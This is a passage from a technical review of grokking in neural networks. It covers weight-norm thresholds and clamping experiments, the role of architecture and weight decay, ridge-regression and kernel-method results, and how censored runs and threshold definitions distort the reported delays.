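The total norm in the table below is each average multiplied by the square root of the number of weights, which follows from the layer sizes. The last column gives the time weight decay alone would take to shrink the initial weights to the norm at grokking.

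| Network and λ | Delay | Average norm at grokking | Total norm | Steps needed by decay alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer MLP, width 256, 0.002 | 32,000 | 0.0695 | 30 | 8,400 |
| MLP with GELU, 0.0005 | 54,000 | 0.0236 | 25 | 14,500 |
| MLP with GELU, 0.001 | 26,000 | 0.0225 | 24 | 7,400 |
| MLP with ReLU, 0.0005 | 180,000 | 0.0219 | 23 | 15,000 |
| Transformer, 1.0 | 58,000 | 0.0254 | 46 | 1,600 |
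| Transformer, 5.0 | 12,000 | 0.0160 | 29 | 400 |

The agreement depends on the measure. The narrow MLP is the outlier by average norm, but by total norm it is close to the others, and the Transformer with a weight decay of 1.0 is the outlier. Neither measure is clearly the right one for comparing networks of different sizes.

The lowest and highest averages among the five wide networks both belong to the Transformer, at different weight decays. So if there is a threshold, it moves by a factor of about 1.6 when only the weight decay changes.

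The averages might also agree for a simpler reason. Manir and Rupa found that the norm fell rapidly towards a low plateau in all six runs. Once a norm has levelled off, it will have about the same value whenever the network groks, whatever causes it to grok.

The timing fits this explanation. Decay alone could have brought the Transformer with λ = 1.0 to its final norm in about 1,600 steps, but the Transformer took more than 58,000 steps to grok. The loss gradient counteracts decay, so the norm falls more slowly than the table suggests. Even so, grokking took 36 times as long as decay alone would take to reach that norm, so the network probably spent most of that time near the point where gradient and decay balance.

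The plateau also affects how to interpret the comparison between the two activation functions. At λ = 0.0005, GELU and ReLU networks grokked at nearly the same norm, but ReLU took more than three times as long. Manir and Rupa conclude that the activation function controls how fast the norm falls to the threshold. But both networks had the same decay rate, so the ReLU network may have reached a similar norm just as early and then taken longer to find the general solution. In that case, the activation function's effect on the delay has little to do with how quickly weight decay works.

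### A law for the delay

Even without a universal threshold, the delay might depend on how far each network's own norm has to fall. Truong and colleagues proposed a norm-separation law based on this idea. They assume that a network has a larger norm when it has memorised its data than when it has found the general solution, and that weight decay moves it from memorisation to the general solution.

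As in Kim's derivation of the 1/λ pattern, weight decay multiplies the weights by about 1 − ηλ per step once the network has fitted its training data. The squared norm V, the sum of the squared weights, therefore changes by

V ← (1 − ηλ)²V ≈ (1 − 2ηλ)V

If V starts at V_mem when the network memorises, it is about V_mem · e^(−2ηλk) after k steps. The time it takes to fall to V_post, its value after grokking, is

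k ≈ ln(V_mem / V_post) / (2ηλ)

If the two norms stay the same, the delay is again proportional to 1/(ηλ), while doubling V_mem only adds a fixed number of steps.

For example, a one-layer Transformer learned addition modulo 97 with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Its squared norm was 4,297 at memorisation and 307 after grokking, a ratio of 14. The logarithm of 14 is about 2.64, so the law predicts a delay of 2.64 / 0.002, or 1,320 steps. The measured delay averaged 950 steps.

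The law was less accurate when Truong and colleagues varied the modulus from 53 to 127. It predicted that the delay would fall from 1,679 steps to 1,004, but the delay fell from 2,086 to 585, more than twice the predicted drop. The formula also uses the norm after grokking, which nobody knows in advance. The group's later version replaces it with a threshold taken from one reference setting.

The two versions differ on how AdamW affects the shrinking of the norm. Truong and colleagues measured a rate of 0.0014 per step for the squared norm and concluded that AdamW speeds up the decay by about 41%. But they compared this with ηλ = 0.001, whereas decay alone would shrink the squared norm at twice that rate, 0.002, so their measurement implies that the network's gradient updates slow the shrinking. In their later work on predicting the delay, they compared the measured rate with 2ηλ and found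 it was only about a quarter as large. Part of the difference between 0.0014 and a quarter of 0.002 comes from the fitting method, since the later fit doesn't allow for the norm levelling off.

In the later measurements, architecture had a modest effect on how fast the weight norm fell. As a fraction of 2ηλ, the rate was 0.24 in a one-layer Transformer and 0.21 in an MLP, but 0.37 in a two-layer Transformer and 0.175 in another with layer normalisation. Even if the norm determines when a network groks, architecture can roughly double the rate at which the norm falls.

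### Shrinking and turning

A fall in the norm can't be the whole explanation. In many networks, scaling all the weights together hardly changes the predictions. To correct its wrong answers, such a network has to change the relative sizes of its weights, and therefore the direction of its weight vector.

Truong and colleagues measured this turn as the angle between the current weights and the weights at memorisation. In networks that grokked addition modulo 97, the angle was about 47° at the jump. Across 12 combinations of settings, architecture and task, it averaged 53°, with a standard deviation of 8°.

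They then intervened just after the network had memorised its data. Three ordinary runs grokked, but three with the norm frozen and three with weight decay switched off did not. In the runs that failed, the weight vector rotated by only 10° to 13°. Shrinking all the weights once by 10% made no clear difference to the delay before grokking, although three runs were too few to rule out a change of less than about 30%.

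Preventing the weight norm from shrinking also prevented most of the change in the weights' direction. This suggests that a large norm delays grokking by making it harder for the weights to change direction, though the networks with a fixed norm might still have grokked with more training.

### Sparse parity

Truong and colleagues also offer a proof of the converse, that if the norm doesn't fall between memorisation and generalisation, there can be no delay. Their evidence comes from sparse parity, with three relevant inputs out of 20, 30 or 40. In all 15 runs, an MLP learned the task without a delay, and with 40 inputs it reached the test threshold slightly before the training one. Its average squared norm rose from between 112 and 141 at memorisation to between 202 and 231 at the end.

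These runs agree with the law but test it only weakly, because a network that never goes through a memorisation stage has no delay to explain, whatever its norm does. Networks can grok on sparse parity, since Lin and Wang found long plateaus on it in some of their runs.

The proof also covers only training in which weight decay dominates after memorisation. Networks that Prieto and colleagues trained with StableMax and no weight decay grokked while their weights grew. Truong and colleagues did use weight decay, but at λ = 2 their Transformer had almost the same squared norm at memorisation as afterwards (599 and 602). Three of ten seeds still grokked, after an average of 43,667 steps. Unless those runs also memorised very late, they had a long delay with almost no separation between the two norms.

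### Holding the norm fixed

Members of the same group then ran a better test, controlling the norm directly. They trained an MLP without normalisation on addition modulo 59, using AdamW with λ = 1, and first let it run freely to find its natural norm at grokking, about 54.5. This value varied by only 1% to 2% between seeds and learning rates, which suggests a threshold.

In new runs, they waited until the network had memorised its data, then rescaled all the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.5. This is called clamping, and it lets the weight vector change direction but not length.

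If the natural norm were a threshold, networks held above it would never grok. All 16 seeds grokked at 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15 times the natural norm, after a median of 1,492, 4,077 and 13,426 steps. There was no single norm that the network had to reach. Raising the norm by 15% roughly tripled the time, which one can write as

time to grok ∝ e^(αρ)

where ρ is the norm relative to its natural value and α is about 7.5. The same exponent fitted four moduli from 41 to 71. At 1.30 times the natural norm, the median was about 28,000 steps, so a limit of 20,000 steps would have made a slow network look like one that can't grok.

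Clamping also cancels nearly all of weight decay's effect, because decay multiplies every weight by the same factor and the clamp reverses this. These networks therefore learned the general solution at a fixed norm, with almost no effect from decay. They needed a suitable norm, and weight decay is one way to reach it.

To check whether constant rescaling disturbs training in some other way, Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, copied one partly trained network and continued training the copies under different conditions. The two main copies had their weight norms clamped, one at its current value and the other 15% higher. With a modulus of 59, the first took a median of 7,200 further steps to grok and the second took 24,162. Since both were rescaled in the same way, the difference must come from the value of the norm. The second copy also grokked after its norm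 had gone up, which is hard to reconcile with a law that requires the norm to fall.

The clamp may also explain why all three frozen runs failed to grok. Those networks kept the norm they had at memorisation, about 109, while networks in that setting normally grokked at around 48. If the delay keeps growing exponentially with the norm, a network held at more than twice the usual norm would take too long to grok for anyone to observe it.

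It is uncertain how far the exponential law extends. The clamping runs at up to 1.25 times the natural norm fitted it closely, and growth slowed at 1.30. But these runs used 32-bit numbers, and Truong found that at 1.25 rounding errors were helping the network to grok. A 32-bit run grokked after about 25,000 steps, while a 64-bit run with the same settings had not grokked after 60,000. At 1.15, the two precisions gave nearly the same result. The slower growth at 1.30 may therefore be an artefact of rounding, and there could still be a norm above which networks don't grok.

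The group also claims that no weight decay setting can produce the slow states with norms above the natural value. For modular addition, it tested only weight decays from 1 to 8, and weaker decay leaves larger weights. In the norm-separation experiments, a Transformer's norm after grokking was about 44 at λ = 0.1 and 16 at λ = 1. Weak weight decay may well slow grokking for the same reason that clamping the norm at a high value does.

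### The same test on two architectures

If architecture only affected how quickly weight decay lowers the norm, clamping the norm should remove architecture's influence, because the norm can no longer change. The group repeated the experiment on a one-layer attention model without layer normalisation. Truong later ran a similar comparison with a modulus of 59. The figures are median steps to grok.

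| Norm relative to its natural value | MLP | Attention model | MLP, follow-up | Transformer, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 | not run | not run |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 | 3,675 | 1,238 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 | 12,600 | 16,112 |

In the first pair of columns, the attention model grokked twice as fast as the MLP at the lowest norm but took more than five times as long at the highest. The exponent was about 15 for the attention model and 7.5 for the MLP. The follow-up gives roughly 17 and 8 over the one interval it covers. Architecture therefore still matters when the norm is held fixed, because it determines how much a given excess of norm delays grokking.

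With each network at its natural norm, the MLP was 1.6 times as fast as the attention model in the first experiment, whereas the Transformer was 3 times as fast as the MLP in the second. The MLP's times hardly changed between experiments, but the second experiment's Transformer was about five times as fast as the earlier attention model at both norms, so the set-ups evidently differed in some way that affected speed.

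The difference could have been small, because with an exponent of 15, a 10% error in the natural norm changes the time by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5. A comparison at this point therefore can't rank the architectures. The steeper exponent is better supported, since it appeared both times.

### When the norm stops mattering

Layer normalisation largely removes the link between total norm and the timing of grokking. With it, the total norm at which the attention model grokked varied by 15% to 17% across training fractions, compared with 1% to 2% for the MLP. Clamping any one group of weights changed the time to grok by at most a factor of about two.

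This is because layer normalisation largely cancels changes in the size of the weights just before it. The output layer comes after the last normalisation, so the size of its weights still affects the scores. Its norm at grokking varied much less, by only 3% to 5%.

This weakens Manir and Rupa's comparison, because their Transformer had layer normalisation and their wide MLPs did not, so the same average norm may affect the two kinds of network differently.

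It also suggests that the norm matters because it affects the scores. Larger weights generally produce larger scores, which lead to smaller gradients. To separate the effect of the weight norm from that of score size, Truong clamped an MLP at 1.15 times its natural norm and divided its scores by a fixed temperature τ before calculating the loss, which makes the scores smaller without changing the weights.

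At τ = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the network took 12,600 steps to grok. At τ = 1.7, it took 3,450, slightly fewer than a network at its natural norm with undivided scores. The time to memorise stayed at about 200 steps throughout, so the temperature did not simply speed up all of training. When Truong matched the size of the scores to that of the network at its natural norm, 83% of the extra delay disappeared, or 89% with a modulus of 97.

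So under cross-entropy, most of the effect of a high norm comes from the large scores it produces. The Transformer without layer normalisation also grokked sooner at higher temperatures, but its scores were too erratic to make a similar estimate. The result fits the success of the spherical Transformer, whose design limits the scores directly.

With squared error, the targets fix how large the outputs should be, so the temperature could barely change their size. Raising the norm by 15% still slowed grokking, but by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 instead of 3.4. Truong does not settle what causes this smaller effect.

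### Is the norm a cause?

Several researchers had already argued that the weight norm is at most a correlate of grokking. Golechha reported in 2024 that networks trained on real-world data can grok outside the expected range of norms, and concluded that the norm was not the cause. The researchers who ran the clamping experiments reply that both sides are partly right. They argue that grokking doesn't require a particular norm, which is consistent with Golechha's result, but that the norm still affects how long a network takes to grok. This is a good answer for small arithmetic networks, but nobody in this exchange has clamped the norm on data like Golechha's.

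The reply works less well against Minegishi and colleagues, who in 2023 took networks that had already grokked and kept only their largest weights. They retrained these sparse networks and found that they generalised sooner than full networks with the same weight norm. A law for how the norm affects one network can't explain a difference between two networks whose norms are equal. Removing connections changes the architecture, so this is evidence that architecture affects the timing by a route other than the norm. (The choice of connections also carries information from the earlier training, as the learned activation functions did.)

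Truong found a smaller effect of this sort without removing any weights. Shifting some of the norm between the embeddings and the output layer, while keeping the total fixed, changed the time to grok by up to a factor of 2.2. The distribution of the norm within the network therefore matters too.

Lyle and colleagues attribute much of the timing to the effective learning rate, which falls as the weights grow. The clamping group answers that the norm had a far larger effect than the learning rate. Across the range they tested, it changed the time to grok about 19-fold, while an eightfold change in the learning rate changed it only about twofold. (At the natural norm, the learning rate made a threefold difference.)

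Their figures allow a more direct check. Under AdamW, raising the norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times its natural value lowers the effective learning rate by about a third, which a learning rate about 1.5 times as high should offset. But at the higher norm, the network still needed 16,893 steps with a learning rate eight times as high, compared with 1,492 at the lower norm and the original rate. The effective learning rate therefore can't account for most of the slowdown in this MLP.

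That doesn't refute Lyle and colleagues on the networks they studied, which used normalisation and had a fixed weight norm, so the norm could not have triggered the jump. The clamped MLP had no normalisation, so its norm directly affected its scores. Whether the norm or the effective learning rate affects the timing more seems to depend on whether the network normalises its activations, which is an architectural choice.

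## Do the findings hold for other tasks, amounts of data and kinds of model?

Each comparison of architectures used a fixed amount of training data, but the amount differed between studies. Manir and Rupa trained on 20% of the addition table, Yildirim used 30%, and Truong, Truong and colleagues used 40% when they compared an MLP with a Transformer. This matters because small networks rarely grok below a certain training fraction, and close to that fraction a modest difference between two set-ups can determine whether a network groks. For example, when Janati and colleagues trained on 20% of the table, only training with Muon led to grokking within the budget.

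### How much data a network needs

Ootani measured this threshold with the 11,856-parameter Transformer from the weight decay experiments. The main task was a sum of products, (a·b + c·d) mod M, where a, b, c and d are digits from 0 to 9. There are 10,000 possible inputs. Ootani measured accuracy on 1,000 unseen ones and again used a threshold of 70%. The table shows how many seeds grokked at each training fraction:

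| Task | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of products, modulo 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sum of products, modulo 9 | not run | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sum of products, modulo 10 | not run | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Product of sums, modulo 10 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

With seven possible answers, the network went from failing on every seed to succeeding on every seed as the share of inputs used for training rose from 5% to 10%. With ten, the same change came between 10% and 40%. In a separate experiment with about 8% of the inputs, the network failed on the modulo 10 sum of products on all ten seeds. It learned the same task almost perfectly from 40%, so those failures don't show that the network is too small to learn it.

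The last task in the table, (a + b)·(c + d), has a different structure but a similar threshold to the other modulo 10 task. Ootani therefore suspected that the number of possible answers matters more than the structure of the task, and tested both with ten seeds per combination:

| Training examples | Task | 8 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Sum of products | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
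| 2,000 | Product of sums | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 3,000 | Sum of products | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3,000 | Product of sums | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

With 2,000 examples, increasing the number of answers from 8 to 10 cut the successful runs from 20 of 20 to 7 of 20, a drop far too large to be chance. Changing the structure changed the number of successful runs by at most one. With 3,000 examples nearly every run succeeded, so neither factor could show an effect.

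The evidence that structure hardly matters is weak. Only the runs with 2,000 examples and 10 answers could have shown an effect, and with ten seeds each, they could easily have missed a true difference of tens of percentage points.

The modulus also affects how many unseen problems are equivalent to training problems, as well as the number of possible answers. The inputs are always the digits 0 to 9, and modulo 8 the digits 8 and 0 are interchangeable, as are 9 and 1. With 2,000 training examples, this makes about 38% of the unseen problems equivalent to a training problem, compared with none modulo 10. This overlap isn't enough to reach 70% accuracy, but it could make the task easier to learn.

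Results on a smaller task, (a·b + c) mod M, show that neither explanation is complete. When Ootani trained on 60% of the 1,000 inputs, every seed grokked for moduli up to 8, half did for 9 and three in ten did for 10. At 30%, all ten seeds grokked modulo 6 but none did modulo 5, even though modulo 5 has fewer answers and far more overlap between training and unseen problems. Each digit is equivalent to another modulo 5, so about 92% of unseen problems match a training problem. Ootani attributes the anomaly to the extra structure that arises when the modulus divides ten.

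How the examples are spread over the task also matters. Ootani trained one network on 80 of the 100 possible products and another on 80 of the 100 possible sums, then chained them to compute the sum of products modulo 10. With a weight decay of 0.1, the chain passed the 70% threshold on all ten seeds. A single network trained on 160 complete problems, 1.6% of the total, never did, even when its training examples included the intermediate results. But the chain succeeded partly by memorising, since on some seeds the adding network was accurate only on sums it had seen.

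Irrelevant inputs can lengthen the delay too. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) added between 10 and 40 random bits to the inputs of six arithmetic tasks modulo 7. The delay grew roughly exponentially with the number of added bits, although the network, optimiser and weight decay stayed the same. In the simple two-label model in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, with 360 noise features, raising the number of examples from 400 to 720 cuts the leading factor in the delay formula from 500 to 100.

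### Beyond MLPs and Transformers

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* also covers an LSTM and Mamba, a newer design that likewise reads its input in order. Both grokked modular addition, but the weight decay at which about half the seeds grokked was 0.037 for one and about 0.015 for the other, so the necessary strength again depended on the architecture.

Grokking doesn't require a neural network. In 2023, Miller and colleagues produced it in a linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. The task was to classify whether a number x was positive, given x, x², x³ and sin(100x). The model had only two training examples, and its initial weights were 0.0005 for x and 0.9 for each of the three distracting features. It soon fitted both examples, but its accuracy on other numbers didn't reach the same level until around epoch 2,000.

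Without a penalty on the weights, the model did not grok in a million epochs, and a longer run would not have helped. The gradient of a linear model is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training on two examples can change the four weights along only two directions. The components of the initial weights in the other two directions stay the same unless a penalty shrinks them.

Miller and colleagues also tested Gaussian processes, which predict from the training examples and give more weight to those most similar to the new input. Training adjusts a few settings, such as how close two inputs must be to count as similar. These models grokked on a simple classification task and on sparse parity with 3 relevant inputs out of 40, but not when the team removed the term that penalises complexity. When a Gaussian process learned a sine wave from three initial settings, it grokked only from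 the one that already fitted the data closely with an overly complex curve.

The linear example is contrived, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, and its final accuracy did not reach 100% on every seed. But it shows that a delay can arise without hidden layers or learned features.

### A proof for ridge regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that the same thing happens in ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising the sum of its squared weights. The model predicts θ·φ(x), where φ turns the input into m fixed features and θ holds the m weights. The correct outputs come from a "teacher" of the same form with unknown weights θ*, so a perfect solution exists. There are n training examples, far fewer than m. Gradient descent starts from random weights with variance ν² and minimises

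(1/2n) Σ (θ·φ(xᵢ) − θ*·φ(xᵢ))² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The proof splits the weights into θ∥, which lies in the directions that the training examples span, and θ⊥, which has no effect on any training prediction. As in Kim's derivation of the 1/λ pattern, only weight decay shrinks θ⊥, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step.

Meanwhile, each step shrinks the distance between θ∥ and its final value by a factor of 1 − η(κ + λ) or better. Here κ measures how strongly the training data constrain θ∥ in the direction they constrain least. If λ is much smaller than κ, the model fits its data long before θ⊥ has faded. Xu and colleagues turn this difference in speed into guarantees for three stages, which hold with high probability:

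1. The training error falls below a chosen level ε after at most ln(6B²‖θ₀‖²/ε) / (2ηκ) steps, where θ₀ is the initial weights and B is the largest possible length of φ(x).
2. The test error stays above a level c for at least ln(A) / (4ηλ) steps, where A = (m − n)ν² / [2(√(c/s) + ‖θ*‖)²] and s is the variance of the features in the direction where they vary least.
3. The test error eventually falls below ε and stays there, provided that n is large enough.

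Only the second bound contains λ, so a small enough λ can make the delay arbitrarily long. The standard simulation uses m = 1,000, n = 100, η = 1, λ = 0.0001, ν² = 1 and 0.01 for both error levels. For the random features used there, a sharper version of the bounds gives at most about 1,500 steps to fit the data and at least 12,000 to generalise.

The same formulas show how to remove the delay. Raising λ tenfold cuts the 12,000 steps to 1,200, so the theorem no longer guarantees any delay. Starting with smaller weights also works, because the logarithm in the second bound drops to zero once their variance falls below about 0.09. More training examples also close the gap, by slowing down the fitting. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the delay changed with each of these settings much as the bounds predict, while the number of features had little effect.

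These simulations are a weak test of generalisation, though. With their features and teacher, a model that always outputs zero has a test error of about 0.001, well below the 0.01 threshold for success. Weight decay can therefore get a model below the threshold just by shrinking its initial weights, even if the model has learned nothing about the teacher. Xu and colleagues also trained both layers of a ReLU network and saw similar trends, but the correct output there was zero for every input, so shrinking the weights was again enough. The theorem also covers harder cases, in which a model has to learn the teacher to succeed.

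Xu and colleagues conclude that tuning can prevent grokking without fundamental changes to the architecture. Their proof supports this for ridge regression. It also shows that grokking doesn't require attention, depth or nonlinearity, so no particular architecture is necessary.

Architecture could still affect grokking in neural networks. The theorem doesn't compare architectures, and both of its bounds depend on the features φ through κ, B and s. In a neural network, these features depend on the architecture, so two models with different features can have different delays at the same η and λ. The features also stay fixed in ridge regression, whereas a network that groks modular addition has to learn them.

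### Grokking without gradient descent

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, studied a method that does learn features but isn't a neural network. Their recursive feature machine builds on a kernel machine, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training example. One of their versions defines the similarity of inputs x and x′ as (xᵀMx′)², where the matrix M determines which combinations of inputs count. The method works as follows:

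1. Start with an M that treats every input equally.
2. Solve directly for a predictor that fits all the training examples exactly.
3. Measure how the predictions respond to small changes in each input, average this over the training examples, and use the result to set a new M.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Training accuracy is 100% from the first round. On addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 61, test accuracy stayed near zero for about eight rounds and then rose sharply to 100%. During those eight or so rounds, M was steadily developing a pattern in which each row of a block repeats the row above, shifted by one place. For multiplication and division, the pattern appears after reordering the numbers. Such matrices are closely related to sines and cosines. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable matrices of this kind, trained on the full subtraction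 table, computes the Fourier solution.

The method uses neither gradient descent nor weight decay, so neither is necessary for grokking. Mallinar and colleagues add that the size of a network's weights can't be the basis of a general explanation. They are right, but this doesn't weaken the evidence that the weight norm affects when small MLPs grok. The method may still involve some regularisation, because solving for the predictor directly normally picks the smallest of the many solutions that fit the training data.

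The result is some evidence that model design matters. The first round is an ordinary kernel machine with fixed features, and its test accuracy is near zero. The later rounds succeed because the method can change its features, which an ordinary kernel machine can't do however carefully it is tuned.

Recursive feature machines also have a data threshold. On addition modulo 97, test accuracy rose steeply when the training fraction reached about 25%, but test loss improved gradually. The threshold may therefore be sharp partly because performance was measured by accuracy.

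Mallinar and colleagues then multiplied an MLP's inputs by a fixed random matrix with the shifted-row pattern and trained the MLP on 17.5% of the table modulo 61. It reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, with little delay. The same MLP without the matrix did not reach that accuracy in 3,000 epochs. The matrix is in effect an extra layer that doesn't train, so this is another architectural change that removes the delay. The result also suggests that the amount of data a network needs depends on its architecture. However, like the learned activation functions, the matrix carries information about the task, in this case that the numbers wrap round.

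### Images and text

Researchers tend to produce grokking on images by using both fewer training examples and larger initial weights, which makes it hard to tell which change caused it. In Chou and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the MLP that grokked had 1,000 training images and started with weights six times the usual size, while the one that did not grok had 10,000 images and started with weights of the usual size.

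Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, trained an MLP, a convolutional network and a one-layer image Transformer on handwritten digits, and an MLP on pictures of clothing. Stronger weight decay made the networks generalise earlier. This fits their theory, in which the spread of a network's activations within each class limits its test error. After the network has fitted its training data, this spread keeps shrinking at a rate that depends on weight decay.

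These experiments support the claim about regularisation outside arithmetic, but they don't compare architectures fairly. Sakamoto and Sato multiplied the MLP's initial weights by eight, but doing the same to the convolutional network made it unstable, so it needed a different set-up. Giving every network the same initial scale would be the obvious control, but this instability may make that impossible.

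In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, adding sharpness-aware minimisation to weight decay cut the number of epochs before grokking on modular addition by up to a factor of four. The saving in computation is smaller because each step takes more work to compute. A similar speed-up appeared with convolutional networks on photographs, small language models on sentence sentiment, MLPs on digits and LSTMs on film reviews. This is evidence that the optimiser matters on several kinds of data. These results can't show how much architecture matters, because the architecture changes along with the dataset, and the paper acknowledges that causes are hard to isolate on these tasks.

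Language-model pretraining is further still from the original experiments, because it has no small training set for the model to fit first. Muckatira and colleagues therefore created a substitute by dividing examples of five grammatical patterns according to the model's exposure to them during training. Models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters reached high accuracy on the "training" examples before the "validation" examples. A similar delay can therefore occur in text, but all three models have the same basic design, so the experiment did not test whether another architecture would shorten it.

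## How far can the measurements be trusted?

The ranking of two optimisers can reverse when nothing changes except the definition of grokking. Most studies record the step at which test accuracy first reaches a threshold, but some networks reach it, collapse and take thousands more steps to recover. Wang found a clear case with Muon, which normally uses five rounds of an approximation to even out each update. Wang also tried a version with one round and no scaling factor. On addition modulo 97, the averages over eight seeds were:

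| Optimiser | Test accuracy first reaches 95% | Test accuracy stays at 95% or above from |
|---|---|---|
| One-round version | 1,395 | 3,800 |
| Muon | 1,750 | 1,750 |
| AdamW | 2,388 | 4,932 |

The one-round version first crosses the accuracy threshold 20% faster than Muon, a significant difference (p = 0.005). But it takes more than twice as long as Muon to cross the threshold and stay above it, because its accuracy collapsed on six of the eight seeds, falling as low as 23%. In a separate sweep at a learning rate of 0.003, Muon took 881 steps to first reach 95% accuracy, more than AdamW and two Muon variants. However, it took 6,631 steps to reach 95% and stay there, fewer than any of those three.

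Tveit and colleagues recorded only the first epoch in which validation accuracy reached 95%. Their finding that models grok sooner with Muon than with AdamW therefore doesn't show which optimiser reached a lasting solution sooner.

Sustained crossing is also an imperfect measure because it depends on how long the experimenter tracks the run. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* followed 20 Transformers for 20,000 epochs, and 16 still generalised at the end. A shorter study could have counted some of the other four as lasting successes. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* counts a run as grokked if test accuracy stays at 98% for three checks in a row. That rule doesn't depend on the length of the run, but it misses any later collapse.

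The spacing of the checks also limits precision, because researchers know only that an event happened between two checks. Statisticians call this interval censoring, and *Effect of right censoring bias on survival analysis* (2020) describes the problem in medical trials. It probably explains why Manir and Rupa give two sets of times for what looks like the same introductory run. Checks every 1,000 steps would put memorisation at step 1,000 and grokking at step 33,000, while checks every 2,000 steps would put them at 2,000 and 34,000. An error of this size hardly matters for a delay of 32,000 steps, but it would matter for networks that grok within 2,000 steps.

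The threshold can also change a ranking. In *What a Reporting Convention Hides*, Wei, Wang and Ling (2026) compared optimisers on simulated quantum circuits, with the settings held fixed. Adam reached a loose target first from 68 of 80 starting points, but a method that needs more computation per step reached a strict target first from 77 of them. Grokking is usually too abrupt for the threshold to matter this much, except in networks that generalise only partly. When Ootani raised the threshold from 70% to 80%, the success rate at a weight decay of 0.1 fell from 90% to 70%.

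### Runs that never finish

Manir and Rupa average only the runs that grokked, so their mean delay depends on how long they train. Their two-layer MLP had delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and a fifth run did not grok within the budget of 400,000 steps. The mean of the four runs that grokked is 72,000, more than twice the delay of any of the first three. If training had stopped at step 200,000, the fourth run would also have been excluded and the mean would have fallen to 26,000, making the same network look nearly three times as fast.

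The median over all five runs is 32,000 steps, however long the unfinished fifth run would have taken. This method works whenever more than half the runs finish and the unfinished ones rank last. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) uses the same principle in a general comparison of training methods, assigning an infinite time to any run that misses its target.

Another option is to treat each unfinished run as if it had finished at the last step of its budget. The two-layer network's fifth run had gone 398,000 steps since memorising, so that network's average becomes about 137,000 steps. The eight-layer network, with two unfinished runs, averages about 179,000, although it had looked more than twice as fast as the two-layer network when only finished runs were counted.

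Leaving out failures can also understate the difference between optimisers. In Janati and colleagues' sweep, the average delay among successful settings was 30,100 steps for AdamW and 12,544 for Muon, a ratio of 2.4. But four of the eleven AdamW settings did not grok within 100,000 steps, while every Muon setting did. Counting those four as 100,000 steps each raises AdamW's average to about 55,000 and the ratio to 4.4. Both ratios come from a whole sweep, including poor settings, so neither is a fair estimate of the difference between tuned optimisers.

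Wei and colleagues found a similar effect when they pooled results from several circuits. One optimiser needed 1.11 times as much computation as Adam when they excluded its runs that missed the target, and 2.24 times as much when they counted each of those runs as using the full budget. Once they had tuned both optimisers for the target, every run reached it and the two calculations agreed. The way failed runs are counted also doesn't affect Manir and Rupa's comparison of MLPs and Transformers at preset weight decays, because all ten runs grokked, but it can affect their results on depth and activation functions.

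### Survival analysis

When some patients are still alive at the end of a medical study, survival analysis treats their survival times as right-censored, meaning that the event had not happened by a known time. *Too much information* (2022) applies survival analysis to logic-solving programs that researchers stop after a time limit, which is much like stopping a network before it groks.

The usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. For grokking, it estimates the share of runs that have not grokked by time t:

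S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all grokking times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that grok at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that, just before tᵢ, were still training and had not grokked. For the two-layer MLP, the estimate falls from 1 to 4/5 at a delay of 20,000 steps, to 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6 at 26,000, to 0.4 at 32,000 and to 0.2 at 210,000, after which it stays constant. The median delay, where the curve passes 0.5, is again 32,000 steps.

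This is just counting when budgets are equal, but the estimator becomes useful when they differ. Suppose the fifth run had stopped 30,000 steps after memorising. It would still count among the runs at risk at 20,000 and 26,000 steps, but not at 32,000, where the curve would drop from 0.6 to 0.3. The calculation uses the short run's data without requiring a guess at when it would have grokked.

The method assumes that the decision to stop a run does not depend on how likely the run is to grok. Manir and Rupa violated this assumption in their weight decay sweep, where they stopped training MLPs that had not memorised the training data by step 60,000. Those runs were less likely to grok than the ones that continued, so treating them as ordinary censored runs would overestimate the probability of grokking. It is better to report failure to memorise as a separate outcome.

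Leaving out failed runs can also distort a fitted law. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained MLPs with AdamW in 384 configurations, using one seed each. Of these runs, 28 diverged and 59 did not grok within 150,000 steps. Among the remaining 297, the time to grok was proportional to λ^−0.64, a weaker dependence than the 1/λ law. Doubling the training fraction divided the time to grok by about 4, while doubling the width, an architectural change, divided it by only 1.2.

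The exclusions may explain part of the weak dependence on weight decay (λ). Fewer than 60% of runs grokked at a weight decay of 0.1, compared with nearly all at 1.0 or above. The fit therefore leaves out many of the slowest runs where decay was weakest, which makes decay's effect look smaller. Kataria also fitted a survival model to all 356 completed runs and found effects with the same signs, which supports their direction but not their estimated size.

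### When a short budget looks like a barrier

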